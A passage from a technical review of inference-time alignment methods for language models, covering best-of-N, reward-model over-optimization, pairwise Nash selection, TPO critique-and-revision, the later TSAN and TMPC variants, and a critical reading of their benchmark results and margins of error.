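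Sriraman and Block still find over-optimization. They bound the loss from the reward model's mistakes at about N · ε · log(1/ε), where ε is now the share of wrongly ordered pairs. If the reward model misorders just 1% of pairs, the bound for N = 60 is 60 × 0.01 × 4.6 ≈ 2.8, ignoring the constant factor. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at this N. It describes how losses can grow with N, but a developer can't use it to choose N.

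The guarantee is also weaker when the opponent is a different model, as in AlpacaEval. The loss from mistakes is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's probability of giving the same answer. L could be huge for long answers.

Sriraman and Block suggest a small change to best-of-N to stop quality from declining at large N. The system draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,024 and M = 64, it would pick from the top 16. Increasing N then gives a more accurate estimate of where the top 1/64 begins, without making the selection more extreme. If the reward model were perfect, this rule would beat a single sample about 99.2% of the time, so making the selection less extreme would lower the win rate only slightly. They also prove that the pessimistic method of Huang and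 colleagues can have a much lower win rate than this rule. However, M still needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

Others have tried adding a KL penalty to best-of-N, including Khalaf and colleagues in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Sriraman and Block think none of these earlier fixes has much better theoretical guarantees than best-of-N.

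### Learning from earlier samples

All the methods so far draw every answer from the same distribution. Yu and colleagues ask whether a model could do better if its prompt included some of its earlier answers. They assume that the model's training text came from a mixture of sources, some of which answer a given question better than others. Good answers in the prompt would then make the model more likely to continue in the style of the better sources.

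For example, suppose a model writes 10% of its answers in a careful style, and 10% of those score highly. It writes the other 90% in a careless style, and only 0.1% of those score highly. Overall, an answer has a 1.1% chance of scoring highly. Once the prompt contains one high-scoring answer, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the careful style at 92%, and the chance that the next answer will score highly rises to 9.2%.

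Yu and colleagues' method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-N, uses this effect. The model writes one answer at a time, and the system adds an answer to the prompt only if its score passes a threshold. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this method can reach a given quality with fewer samples than any method that draws all its answers from the original prompt. It saves samples on hard questions, where good answers are rare but clearly belong to one source. On easy questions, best-of-N finds a good answer before the filtering can help.

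The experiments used two small Qwen3 models and five sets of mathematics and science questions. The method generally beat both best-of-N and a version that kept earlier answers regardless of score. Its lead lasted or grew with more samples on MATH500 and one set of competition problems, but the alternatives gradually caught up on the other three sets. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well on MATH500, while 0.90 let in too many bad answers and 0.99 rejected nearly everything.

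The theory assumes the reward is exact, so it does not account for over-optimization. With a real reward model, an overrated answer could enter the prompt and lead to more answers like it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and saw a slight drop in accuracy at large budgets when they used a reward model that scored only final answers. They did not test open-ended requests, but their analysis offers one possible reason why TPO, which also shows the model its earlier answers, might use samples more efficiently than best-of-N.

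### Stopping early

A fixed N wastes compute on easy prompts, where a good answer may arrive after a few attempts. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats the decision of when to stop generating answers as a version of Pandora's Box, a classic economics problem in which someone can pay to open boxes one at a time and keep the best prize found. Here each box is another answer, and the prize is its reward.

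If the distribution of rewards is known, the best strategy is to stop as soon as an answer reaches a threshold τ, which satisfies

average of max(0, reward − τ) = cost of one more answer

The threshold τ is the reward at which the expected improvement from another answer equals the penalty for generating it. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the penalty for each answer is 0.05 in the same units. Then τ is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Each answer has a 5% chance of reaching τ, so the system generates 20 answers on average. It will stop after one or two on some prompts and generate well over 20 on others.

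In practice, the reward distribution is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the rewards seen so far and deliberately overestimate it so that the system doesn't stop too soon. They also rescale the rewards for each prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula to compare each answer with an estimate of the prompt's 99th-percentile reward.

On two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, this method obtained the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers. At an average of 60 answers per question, that would be a useful reduction, but it would still leave 39 to 51 answers to generate. The comparison also relies on the reward model's own score rather than an independent judge's. Because the method decides after each answer whether to continue, it loses some of the speed of generating answers in parallel.

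### Comparing answers in pairs

A single score per answer can't represent every pattern of preferences. For example, a majority of a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

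Their Best-of-Nash method draws N answers and runs the preference model on every pair. It then computes a Nash equilibrium, which gives each answer a probability of being chosen such that none of the N answers would beat the chosen one more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose each a third of the time if all the majorities were the same size. If one answer beats all the others, it returns that answer. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, finds an approximate equilibrium through repeated small adjustments.

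Hosseini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 SFT model and a preference model of the same size. They drew 64 answers to each of 100 prompts from three datasets, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the chosen answers against reference answers from the datasets. These are the win rates in percent, with draws counting as half:

| Dataset | SFT model, one answer | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
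|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

The improvements are large, and the judge saw each pair in both orders, which guards against position bias. The main finding is that both methods matched a DPO model trained from the same SFT model. But Hosseini and colleagues made this comparison only on TLDR, a summarisation dataset, because the DPO model had been trained on the other two datasets and they considered it unfair to use them. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods match the DPO model on the general requests it was trained for. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate of 73.5% is up to about ±9 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

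Another experiment started from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on HelpSteer2. Fine-tuning it with a Nash-based method raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while refinement at inference time reached 50.5% with Best-of-Nash and 52.0% with Nash Mirror Descent. All three methods used the same 8-billion-parameter preference model. However, the fine-tuning made only a single pass over the data, and refinement used a preference model 13 times the size of the starting model on every question. The result shows that refinement can beat light fine-tuning of a small model, but it doesn't show that refinement would beat a well-tuned model.

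It is also unclear how much the equilibrium adds. Hosseini and colleagues tried a simpler rule that returns the answer with the highest average probability of beating the others. It scored 72.5, 67.9 and 45.7 on the three datasets, close to Best-of-Nash each time. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers they checked, one answer beat all the rest, so the methods had to agree. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, with 128 samples and reward and preference models trained on the same data, Best-of-Nash beat ordinary best-of-N by 68% to 64%. If that test also used 100 prompts, the four-point gap could easily be chance.

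The theory also doesn't explain the success with 64 samples, because the proof for Best-of-Nash requires N to be greater than the number of answers the model could possibly give. Ordinary text has far too many possible answers for that. Hosseini and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is still necessary when the starting model gives good answers almost no probability.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since 64 answers make 2,016 pairs. If the preference model is as large as the language model and reads both answers in full each time, the comparisons take about 63 times as much compute as writing the answers, not counting the prompt. A preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters would reduce this to about three times as much, and it gave similar win rates on TLDR.

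## Critique and revision on a 70-billion-parameter model

Best-of-N can only return an answer the starting model wrote to the plain question, while critique and revision can also produce answers the model would rarely have written unprompted. The main large-scale test of this idea is TPO, which Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The published abstract repeats their original claim about surpassing Meta's Instruct model.

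### How the loop works

In ordinary training, a loss measures how far a model's output is from what the developer wants, and a gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. TPO replaces both with text. Its "textual loss" is a critique of two answers, and its "textual gradient" is advice on how to improve the better one. The prompts for advice and rewriting come from TextGrad, a 2024 framework for improving text through written feedback.

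Li and colleagues set out the procedure as follows, where N is the width and D is the number of rounds:

1. The language model writes N answers to the user's question.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the system stores the answers with their scores.
3. The system picks the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer from everything stored so far.
4. The language model writes a critique of the two, explaining why one was chosen and the other rejected.
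5. The language model turns the critique into advice for improving the chosen answer.
6. The language model writes N new answers that follow the advice, and the reward model scores them.
7. After D rounds of steps 3 to 6, the system returns the highest-scoring answer from any round.

The critique prompt contains the question and the two answers, and it identifies the higher-scoring answer without giving the scores. The reward model outputs no reasons, so the language model has to infer why that answer scored higher. Each critique therefore uses only one comparison from the reward model, and most of the ideas for improving the answer must come from the language model.

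The store keeps every answer, so if the rewrites score higher than the originals, the lowest-scoring answer will usually be one of the first N in every round. Later critiques then compare an improved answer with the same poor one, and the contrast may provide little new information. This could be one reason the first round brought the largest gain for every model that improved.

### An example

In one published example, a user asks whether it is true that many British people once believed spaghetti grew on trees. The highest-scoring answer, of about 100 words, explains that the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast the story as an April Fools' hoax in 1957. The lowest-scoring answer, half as long, calls the broadcast a fake news report and adds that viewers rang the BBC to ask how to grow their own trees.

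The critique favours the first answer because it has more detail and context. It also says that only the first answer identifies the story as a hoax, which is unfair because the other answer calls it a fake report from 1 April. It then recommends organising the information better, describing the public's reaction, adding a summary and quoting someone involved.

The rewritten answer keeps nearly all of the original text and adds about 90 words, some of them useful. It includes the detail about viewers ringing the BBC, which appears in the rejected answer but not in the chosen one, so revision has combined the two, which best-of-N cannot do. But the rewrite also says that a viewer asked whether to "place a sprig of spaghetti in a tin of tomato sauce", which in the usual account was the BBC's joking reply to people who rang in. The model was following the advice to add a quotation and had no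 source to consult.

Another example has the same weakness. A user asks about AI tools for 2D animation, the advice is to add prices, and the rewrite lists a price or "free" for all seven tools. Nothing in the loop can check those prices. A reward model that tends to score specific answers higher would reward them even if they were wrong.

### Counting the calls

Each round adds N answers, one critique and one passage of advice. With the initial N answers, the total number of calls to the language model is

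calls = N(D + 1) + 2D

The reward model also has to score all N(D + 1) answers. Speed depends more on how many steps must run in sequence. The model can write the N answers in a batch at the same time, but it needs the scores to write each critique, the critique to write the advice, and the advice to write the new answers. This makes 1 + 3D sequential writing steps.

| Method | Answers | Critiques and advice | Total calls | Steps in sequence |
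|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| TPO, 2 rounds of width 5 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| TPO, 5 rounds of width 20 | 120 | 10 | 130 | 16 |

If every passage is about as long as an answer, a user of the standard setting waits roughly seven times as long as for an ordinary answer, even on hardware that can generate all five answers at once. Best-of-60 needs three times as many calls as standard TPO but adds no waiting on such hardware. Some calls take more computation than others, since the model must read two full answers before writing a critique. Li and colleagues put the total for one query at about 9.3 PFLOP.

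### The reward model behind the scores

The main reward model in these experiments is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. *OffsetBias* (2024) traces the model's training data to RLHFlow's public collection. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), that collection contains about 700,000 preference pairs, including pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF and on general instructions from UltraFeedback. The "unaligned" model is therefore guided by a reward model trained on far more comparisons than the roughly 64,000 that Li and colleagues used for their DPO model, although the same reward model also labelled those 64,000.

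In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, which is itself preference-tuned, using one pass over the training data. They tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher; random guessing would get 50%. The model was right on 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs and 86.4% of reasoning pairs, but on only 65.1% of difficult chat pairs.

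Such a reward model can easily distinguish a good answer from a careless one, but it is much less reliable when both answers look good. These pairs become more common as refinement goes on, so TPO should work best at the start, when the answers still differ a lot in quality.

Developers can also apply different preferences without retraining the main model by swapping in a different reward model, as Li and colleagues did with Tülu 3's.

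### Results for the SFT model

The table adds results for the second reward model, the larger setting and mathematics to those given earlier. The MATH-500 column gives the percentage of problems solved, and the other columns give win rates in percent. Li and colleagues used FsfairX except where the table names the Tülu 3 reward model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
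|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| SFT, 2 rounds of 5 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 2 rounds of 5, Tülu 3 reward model | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| SFT, 5 rounds of 20 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |

After two rounds of refinement, the SFT model beats Instruct on every measure in the table except length-controlled AlpacaEval. The choice of reward model makes little difference. The Arena-Hard lead of about 11 points is well outside the margin of error for 500 prompts. The 4.8-point lead on MATH-500 is less certain, since its margin of error is about ±5.7 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated and about ±4.1 if their correlation is 0.5.

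In the larger setting, which uses 130 calls per question, the SFT model also scores 0.9 points above Instruct on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but that is too small to count as a real lead. Going from 19 calls to 130 added 7.8 points on Arena-Hard and only 0.6 on MATH-500.

More refinement also seems to make the answers longer. The raw AlpacaEval win rate is 7.5 points higher than the length-controlled one after two rounds of TPO, and 17.9 points higher in the larger setting.

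### Mathematics

The MATH-500 results are harder to attribute to style, because each answer is either right or wrong. TPO raised the SFT model's score by 9.4 points, while DPO raised it by 1.6. Both methods started from the same model and used the same reward model, and the difference in their gains shows the experiment's clearest advantage for refinement over preference training.

The training data may explain much of it. The DPO model learned from general instructions in UltraFeedback. Lambert and colleagues included mathematics prompts in their preference training, from about 35,000 available, and their DPO stage raised the same SFT model's score by 8.6 points on a different version of the MATH test. TPO's gain is about the same size. Refinement had the advantage of working on each test problem, whereas the DPO model had to generalise from training prompts mostly about other subjects.

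It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from rewriting. TPO chooses the highest-scoring of 15 solutions, and selection alone would probably have raised the score. Li and colleagues compare TPO with best-of-N, but not on MATH-500. A majority vote over the same number of solutions would be another useful baseline, since it needs no reward model or critiques.

### Giving tuned models the same refinement

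Besides Instruct, Li and colleagues applied standard TPO to Mistral Small, a tuned model with 22 billion parameters. These are the gains in points, all with the FsfairX reward model:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 70 billion | +5.2 | +23.7 | +25.6 | +9.4 |
| Instruct, 70 billion | +2.2 | +13.6 | +10.5 | +5.2 |
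| Mistral Small, 22 billion | +7.7 | +22.0 | +18.4 | +4.6 |

On MATH-500, as on Arena-Hard, equal refinement brings the SFT model level with Instruct (71.2 and 71.6). Instruct keeps its lead only on AlpacaEval.

More refinement does not fully make up the difference either. With 130 calls, the SFT model's length-controlled win rate is 37.8, slightly below the 39.1 that Instruct reaches with 19. On Arena-Hard, the SFT model moves ahead, 77.5 to 69.5, but it uses nearly seven times as many calls, and Instruct would presumably improve with 130 calls too.

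Mistral Small, a tuned model, gained more from TPO than the untuned SFT model on length-controlled AlpacaEval and nearly as much on the raw measure. This complicates the idea that TPO mainly supplies what preference training would have taught, because a tuned model should then gain less, as Instruct does. Mistral Small's final length-controlled score was 53.4, about 20 points above the refined SFT model's, with less than a third of the parameters. The two models differ in much more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't show why, but it does suggest that the choice of starting model can matter more than whether refinement is used.

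### How hard the baselines are to beat

Instruct was never especially strong on AlpacaEval, so beating it there is less impressive than the model's reputation suggests. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, its length-controlled win rate was 33.4, compared with 47.7 for Qwen 2.5, a tuned model of similar size from Alibaba. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Instruct model reached only 38.5. Nemotron, which Nvidia made by training the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model further, scored 66.1, although its average over all 12 benchmarks was slightly lower than Instruct's.

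Those scores come from a different test setup, in which Instruct scored 3.5 points lower than in Li and colleagues' tests. Even so, the range of scores among tuned models is far wider than the gap between Instruct and the refined SFT model. A model that matched Instruct on this benchmark would still score far below the best tuned models of the time.

The DPO model is the better control, but it uses the reward model differently from TPO. TPO uses the reward model to score new answers in every round. The DPO model learned from a fixed set of pairs sampled from the original SFT model, so it received no feedback on the new kinds of answer it began to write as training changed it.

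Online iterative training avoids this problem. After each update, the model writes new answers, the reward model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. Dong and colleagues argue that such methods clearly outperform training on a fixed set, partly because a fixed set covers so few of the answers the changing model may give. A DPO model trained this way over several rounds would have been a closer comparison for TPO, and probably harder to beat.

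The stronger DPO model from Tülu 3 had another advantage over TPO, which builds only on the SFT model's own answers. The DPO model's training pairs also included answers from other language models, which gave it examples of good answers that the SFT model might rarely have written.

### What the reward model's own scores can tell

For HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues report the average score from FsfairX on 500 prompts. Higher is better:

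| Model | Average reward on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| SFT | −4.1 |
| DPO | −2.8 |
| Instruct | −0.5 |
| SFT with TPO, guided by FsfairX | −0.6 |
| SFT with TPO, guided by the Tülu 3 reward model | 0.1 |
| SFT with TPO, 5 rounds of 20, guided by FsfairX | 0.4 |
| Instruct with TPO, guided by FsfairX | 1.3 |

Most of the scores for refined models are circular because FsfairX both chose the answers and scored them, and its training data includes HH-RLHF's comparisons.

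The row with the Tülu 3 reward model does not have this problem, because one reward model chose the answers and another scored them. The gain over the SFT model is 4.2 points, larger than when FsfairX both chose and scored the answers, so the improvement in reward is not just an artefact of using one model for both tasks. The two reward models may still share some biases, because both were trained partly on data built on UltraFeedback prompts.

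Answers chosen with the Tülu 3 reward model got higher FsfairX scores than answers chosen with FsfairX itself. This is strange, because choosing by FsfairX score must give the highest FsfairX score from any given set of answers. Unless the difference is chance, the Tülu 3 reward model must have led to a better set of answers, perhaps by picking more useful pairs for the critiques.

Reward can also rise without a matching improvement elsewhere. On HH-RLHF, TPO guided by FsfairX scores 2.2 points higher than the DPO model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size between two answers to the same prompt means a 90% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Yet on length-controlled AlpacaEval, TPO and the DPO model score nearly the same, at 33.0 and 32.3. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so this isn't a direct test of over-optimization, but it is a reason not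 to assume that quality improved as much as reward did.

Li and colleagues use the same scores to argue that TPO makes a model more consistent. They measured the standard deviation of the reward across five outputs and found that TPO brought the SFT model's spread below that of the tuned models without TPO. Some of this would happen even if the model became no more reliable, because rewrites based on the same advice and the same earlier answer tend to resemble one another. Selecting the highest-scoring answer also narrows the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the highest of five is about a third smaller than that of a single score.

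### Revision compared with best-of-N

The comparison with best-of-N tests whether rewriting adds anything to selection. Li and colleagues give TPO's win rates for each dataset, in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Dataset | Against best-of-30 | Against best-of-60 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.0 | 59.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| Average | 65.2 | 57.5 |

If each figure comes from 100 prompts, its margin of error is about ±10 points. The lead over best-of-30 is then clear on HH-RLHF and only just outside the margin on the other two datasets. Against best-of-60, the Arena-Hard result is indistinguishable from a tie, and the other two results are borderline.

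Even a tie with best-of-60 would be notable. If TPO's 15 answers were ordinary independent samples and GPT-4's judgments always matched the reward model's, each of the 75 answers would be equally likely to be the best, so TPO would win only 20% of the time. A less reliable judge would move that figure towards 50%, but not past it. Unless the reward model made very poor selections for best-of-60, the rewrites must contain something that GPT-4 rates highly and that is rare among first attempts.

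Part of the advantage may come from length, since these win rates aren't adjusted for it and the advice in TPO regularly leads the model to add text. A length-controlled comparison would show how much of the advantage remains.

The sampling settings may also have weakened best-of-N's results. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which reduces variety by making a model's more likely words even more likely. If they used the same setting for best-of-N, many of the 60 answers may have been very similar. TPO would be less affected because it gets variety from its critiques. A best-of-N system tuned separately might use a higher temperature.

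Li and colleagues also tested the effect of comparing a good answer with a bad one. They ran a simpler loop, called revision, in which the model critiques the best answer so far without seeing a rejected one. Both revision and TPO raised the SFT model's reward round after round, but TPO did better from the second round onwards. Revision helped the tuned models little, while TPO kept improving their scores.

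This supports the view that the contrast gives the model useful information. A model asked to improve its best answer in isolation can only apply its own standards. A tuned model has probably applied most of those already, so it gains little unless the reward model's scores reveal a difference. But the evidence is again based on reward scores, and TPO may just be better at finding answers that FsfairX scores highly.

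### Width or depth

The compute for refinement can go into more answers per round or into more rounds. Li and colleagues varied both for the SFT model on HH-RLHF. Raising the width from 5 to 20 increased the reward before it levelled off, and wider settings needed fewer rounds to reach a given score. They found three settings that reached similar scores:

| Setting | Answers | Total calls | Steps in sequence |
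|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds of width 15 | 45 | 49 | 7 |
| 3 rounds of width 10 | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| 4 rounds of width 5 | 25 | 33 | 13 |

The deepest setting used a third fewer calls than the widest but almost twice as many sequential steps. Width would probably suit a service that answers people in real time, and depth could save compute for one that processes requests overnight.

Li and colleagues used two rounds of width 5 for most of their benchmarks because later rounds added less. The reward curves are only partial evidence for this choice, since FsfairX both guided the refinement and measured its results.

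### The failure at 8 billion parameters

TPO did not work on every model. When Li and colleagues applied it to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model on HH-RLHF, the reward fell over successive rounds.

The curve shows the average reward of the answers written in each round. TPO returns the highest-scoring answer from any round, so the score of its final output cannot fall with more rounds, even if the curve does. If the rewrites are worse than the first answers, TPO will mostly return one of the first answers, which best-of-5 would have selected with less computation.

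Li and colleagues conclude that TPO needs a model that follows instructions well enough to understand a critique and act on it. That is plausible, but standard tests of instruction-following do not separate the success from the failure. One such test, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. These are results from Lambert and colleagues, in percent:

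| Test | Instruct, 8 billion (TPO failed) | Tülu 3 SFT, 70 billion (TPO worked) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.2 | 78.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.5 | 53.7 |

The models are almost equal on IFEval and further apart on knowledge and reasoning. A useful critique must identify what is missing or wrong in an answer, and a good rewrite must supply it. The 8-billion-parameter model may have followed instructions well enough but lacked the knowledge to write good critiques or act on them. Giving it critiques written by the larger model would help test this. If its rewrites then improved, the problem would be its own critiques.

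The failure also shows that preference training is not enough to make TPO work, since the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model had been through it. TPO worked on the 70-billion-parameter SFT model, which had not, so general ability seems to matter more. TPO also worked on the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small, so the minimum size for models of that generation may be between 8 and 22 billion parameters. This is only a rough guess based on one failure and three successes from different model families, and newer small models are more capable than those of 2024.

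Li and colleagues suggest that smaller models might benefit from TPO if developers fine-tuned them to write and follow critiques. This could well work, but it would mean training the models' weights again, which TPO was meant to avoid.

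## Later tests of critique and revision

Two teams later reran TPO, but only as a baseline for their own methods, so they may not have tuned it carefully. Other groups have compared revision with drawing more answers, or have trained separate models to write the criticism.

### Merging several good answers

TPO contrasts a good answer with a bad one and then improves the good one. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, argue that several answers may each be good in a different way, for instance in accuracy or clarity, and that a system should combine them. Their method, TSAN, takes its name from self-attention, the part of a language model that calculates how much each token should draw on the others. TSAN calculates no such weights. It is a series of prompts:

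1. The language model writes several answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system puts the four highest-scoring answers into a numbered list.
3. The language model writes an analysis of each answer's relevance and quality.
4. The language model uses the analysis to write a merged answer.
5. It critiques the merged answer and suggests changes, both to the answer and to the prompts for steps 3 and 4.
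6. It writes four new answers that follow this advice. The four best answers so far go into the next round.
7. After three or five rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

With four starting answers and three rounds, TSAN makes about 28 calls to the language model, compared with 22 for TPO.

Merging candidate answers can cause its own errors. In one published example, a user wants a dialogue with an AI that is "channeling pure love". The merged answer includes a "Key Features Summary" praising its own emotional intelligence, which the model copied from its analysis of the candidates. It also repeats as fact a remark about love that one candidate had attributed, without a source, to the philosopher Jiddu Krishnamurti. One later rewrite opens by saying that it combined information from an attention mechanism.

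### TPO on 4-bit models

Mo and colleagues tested TPO on the same SFT checkpoint and with the same reward model as Li and colleagues, and trained a DPO model by the same recipe. The main difference is that Mo and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This cuts the memory needed to about a quarter but makes the weights less precise. They also used a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard 2, which compares answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini instead of an old version of GPT-4.

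| Model (4-bit) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| SFT with TPO, 3 rounds of 4 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| SFT with TPO, 5 rounds of 4 | 18.3 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| SFT with TSAN, 3 rounds | 18.6 | 17.1 | 8.4 | 28.2 |
| DPO | 9.5 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 25.8 |
| Instruct | 21.7 | 18.2 | 6.8 | 24.0 |

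The models rank much as before. The SFT model with TPO trails Instruct on length-controlled AlpacaEval but leads it on raw win rate and MATH-500. Only the 8-point lead on MATH-500 is clearly outside the margin of error, which is about ±5.5 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated. TPO's large advantage no longer appears on Arena-Hard 2, but that benchmark is so hard for these models that they all score between 5 and 9, which makes them difficult to distinguish.

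TPO leads the DPO model by 8.5 points here, whereas the two originally tied on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Mo and colleagues say that TSAN lifts the SFT model above Instruct. Their table shows small leads on Arena-Hard 2 and MATH-500, but none on either AlpacaEval measure. They also applied TSAN to Instruct, which gives a fairer comparison. With three rounds each, Instruct led the SFT model by 7.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 9.8 points on MATH-500. On MATH-500, this rerun is less favourable to the SFT model than Li and colleagues' tests, in which equal refinement brought the two models level.

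The trouble is that the baseline scores are far too low:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: original | Rerun | MATH-500: original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 3.0 | 61.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO | 32.3 | 9.5 | 63.4 | 25.8 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 21.7 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Mistral Small | 45.7 | 15.8 | 57.6 | 27.6 |

A fault in the test setup, such as a wrong prompt format or a tight limit on answer length, seems a more likely cause of the low scores than the compression. Reducing a large model to 4 bits normally lowers its scores by a few points, not forty, and Mistral Small's scores also fell sharply even though Mo and colleagues do not list it as a 4-bit model. Lambert and colleagues' AlpacaEval score for the SFT checkpoint was close to the original score, and in their tests even Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model did far better on a version of MATH than the 70-billion-parameter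 model does here.

If many of the SFT model's answers were cut off or badly formatted, a reward model could raise the scores just by avoiding those answers. The rerun's 10-point gain for TPO on MATH-500 is close to the original 9.4, but it may therefore have a different cause. This makes the rerun weak evidence about the original result, whether the two agree or disagree.

### Newer and smaller models

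Mo and colleagues also tested two stronger tuned models, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Plus, which outsiders can use only through an API. Their MATH-500 scores look normal, so whatever went wrong with the older models seems not to have affected them. Refinement ran for five rounds:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
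|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 61.6 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B with TPO | 63.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B with TSAN | 67.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen-3-Plus | 65.1 | 68.4 | 47.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen-3-Plus with TSAN | 57.6 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 90.8 |

On gpt-oss, TPO's gains are all small enough to be chance, but TSAN's gains on length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard 2 are too large for that, so merging may still help a strong model when TPO adds little. Mo and colleagues also report gains for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, but two versions of their paper differ on whether the lower set of scores belongs to the plain model or to the model after three rounds of TSAN.

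With TSAN, Qwen-3-Plus's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 3.3 points but its length-controlled rate fell by 7.5, which suggests that TSAN made the answers longer without making them better. Length may also explain part of the 25-point gain on Arena-Hard 2, which Mo and colleagues report without correcting for length.

TSAN also seems to help where TPO failed. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model, it raised the average reward on HH-RLHF over the first few rounds. Mo and colleagues think that a small model finds it easier to combine concrete answers than to act on an abstract critique. The evidence is again the score from the reward model that guided the process, and that score can rise without more correct answers. When TSAN went from three rounds to five on the larger Instruct model, the average reward on MATH-500 rose from −3.35 to −3.03, but the share of problems solved stayed at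 38.0%.

### Planning by segments

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes TMPC, a method that works with units of text longer than a token but shorter than a whole answer. TPO rewrites a whole answer using a single score, which doesn't show which parts were good. Some other methods steer the model token by token, but then the reward has to be computed on text that has barely begun.

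Model predictive control is an engineering technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. TMPC adapts it to text:

1. The language model writes a complete answer.
2. The system splits the answer into segments, typically of three sentences, and scores each one.
3. Segments that score above a threshold go into a small store, where better ones later replace worse ones.
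4. The language model writes three new complete answers, with good segments from the store in its prompt.
5. After three rounds of steps 2 to 4, the system returns the highest-scoring complete answer.

This makes 10 answers in total and needs no written critiques. In one example, a passage translated from a Chinese novel, the first and last sentences score well but the middle one does not. In the first draft, the hero "had to try his best to resist", but in the original he must be confident of getting away safely. The next draft corrects this and also rewords the last sentence, so the stored segments guide the new answer without determining its exact wording.

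All the experiments start from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model, which is already preference-tuned, so they can't show whether refinement brings an unaligned model up to the level of an aligned one. They do compare refinement with further training as ways to add a new preference to a tuned model. This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the SFT and DPO models were trained on the same preference data as the reward model used for TPO, best-of-N and TMPC. But the training was light, making only one pass over the data and updating only a small set of added weights.

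### Translation, long answers and programs

The translation test uses paragraphs of Chinese fiction. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality, and the call counts are Wang, Chen and colleagues' own:

| Method | Calls | To English | To Russian | To German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Instruct, further SFT | 1 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Instruct, further DPO | 1 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
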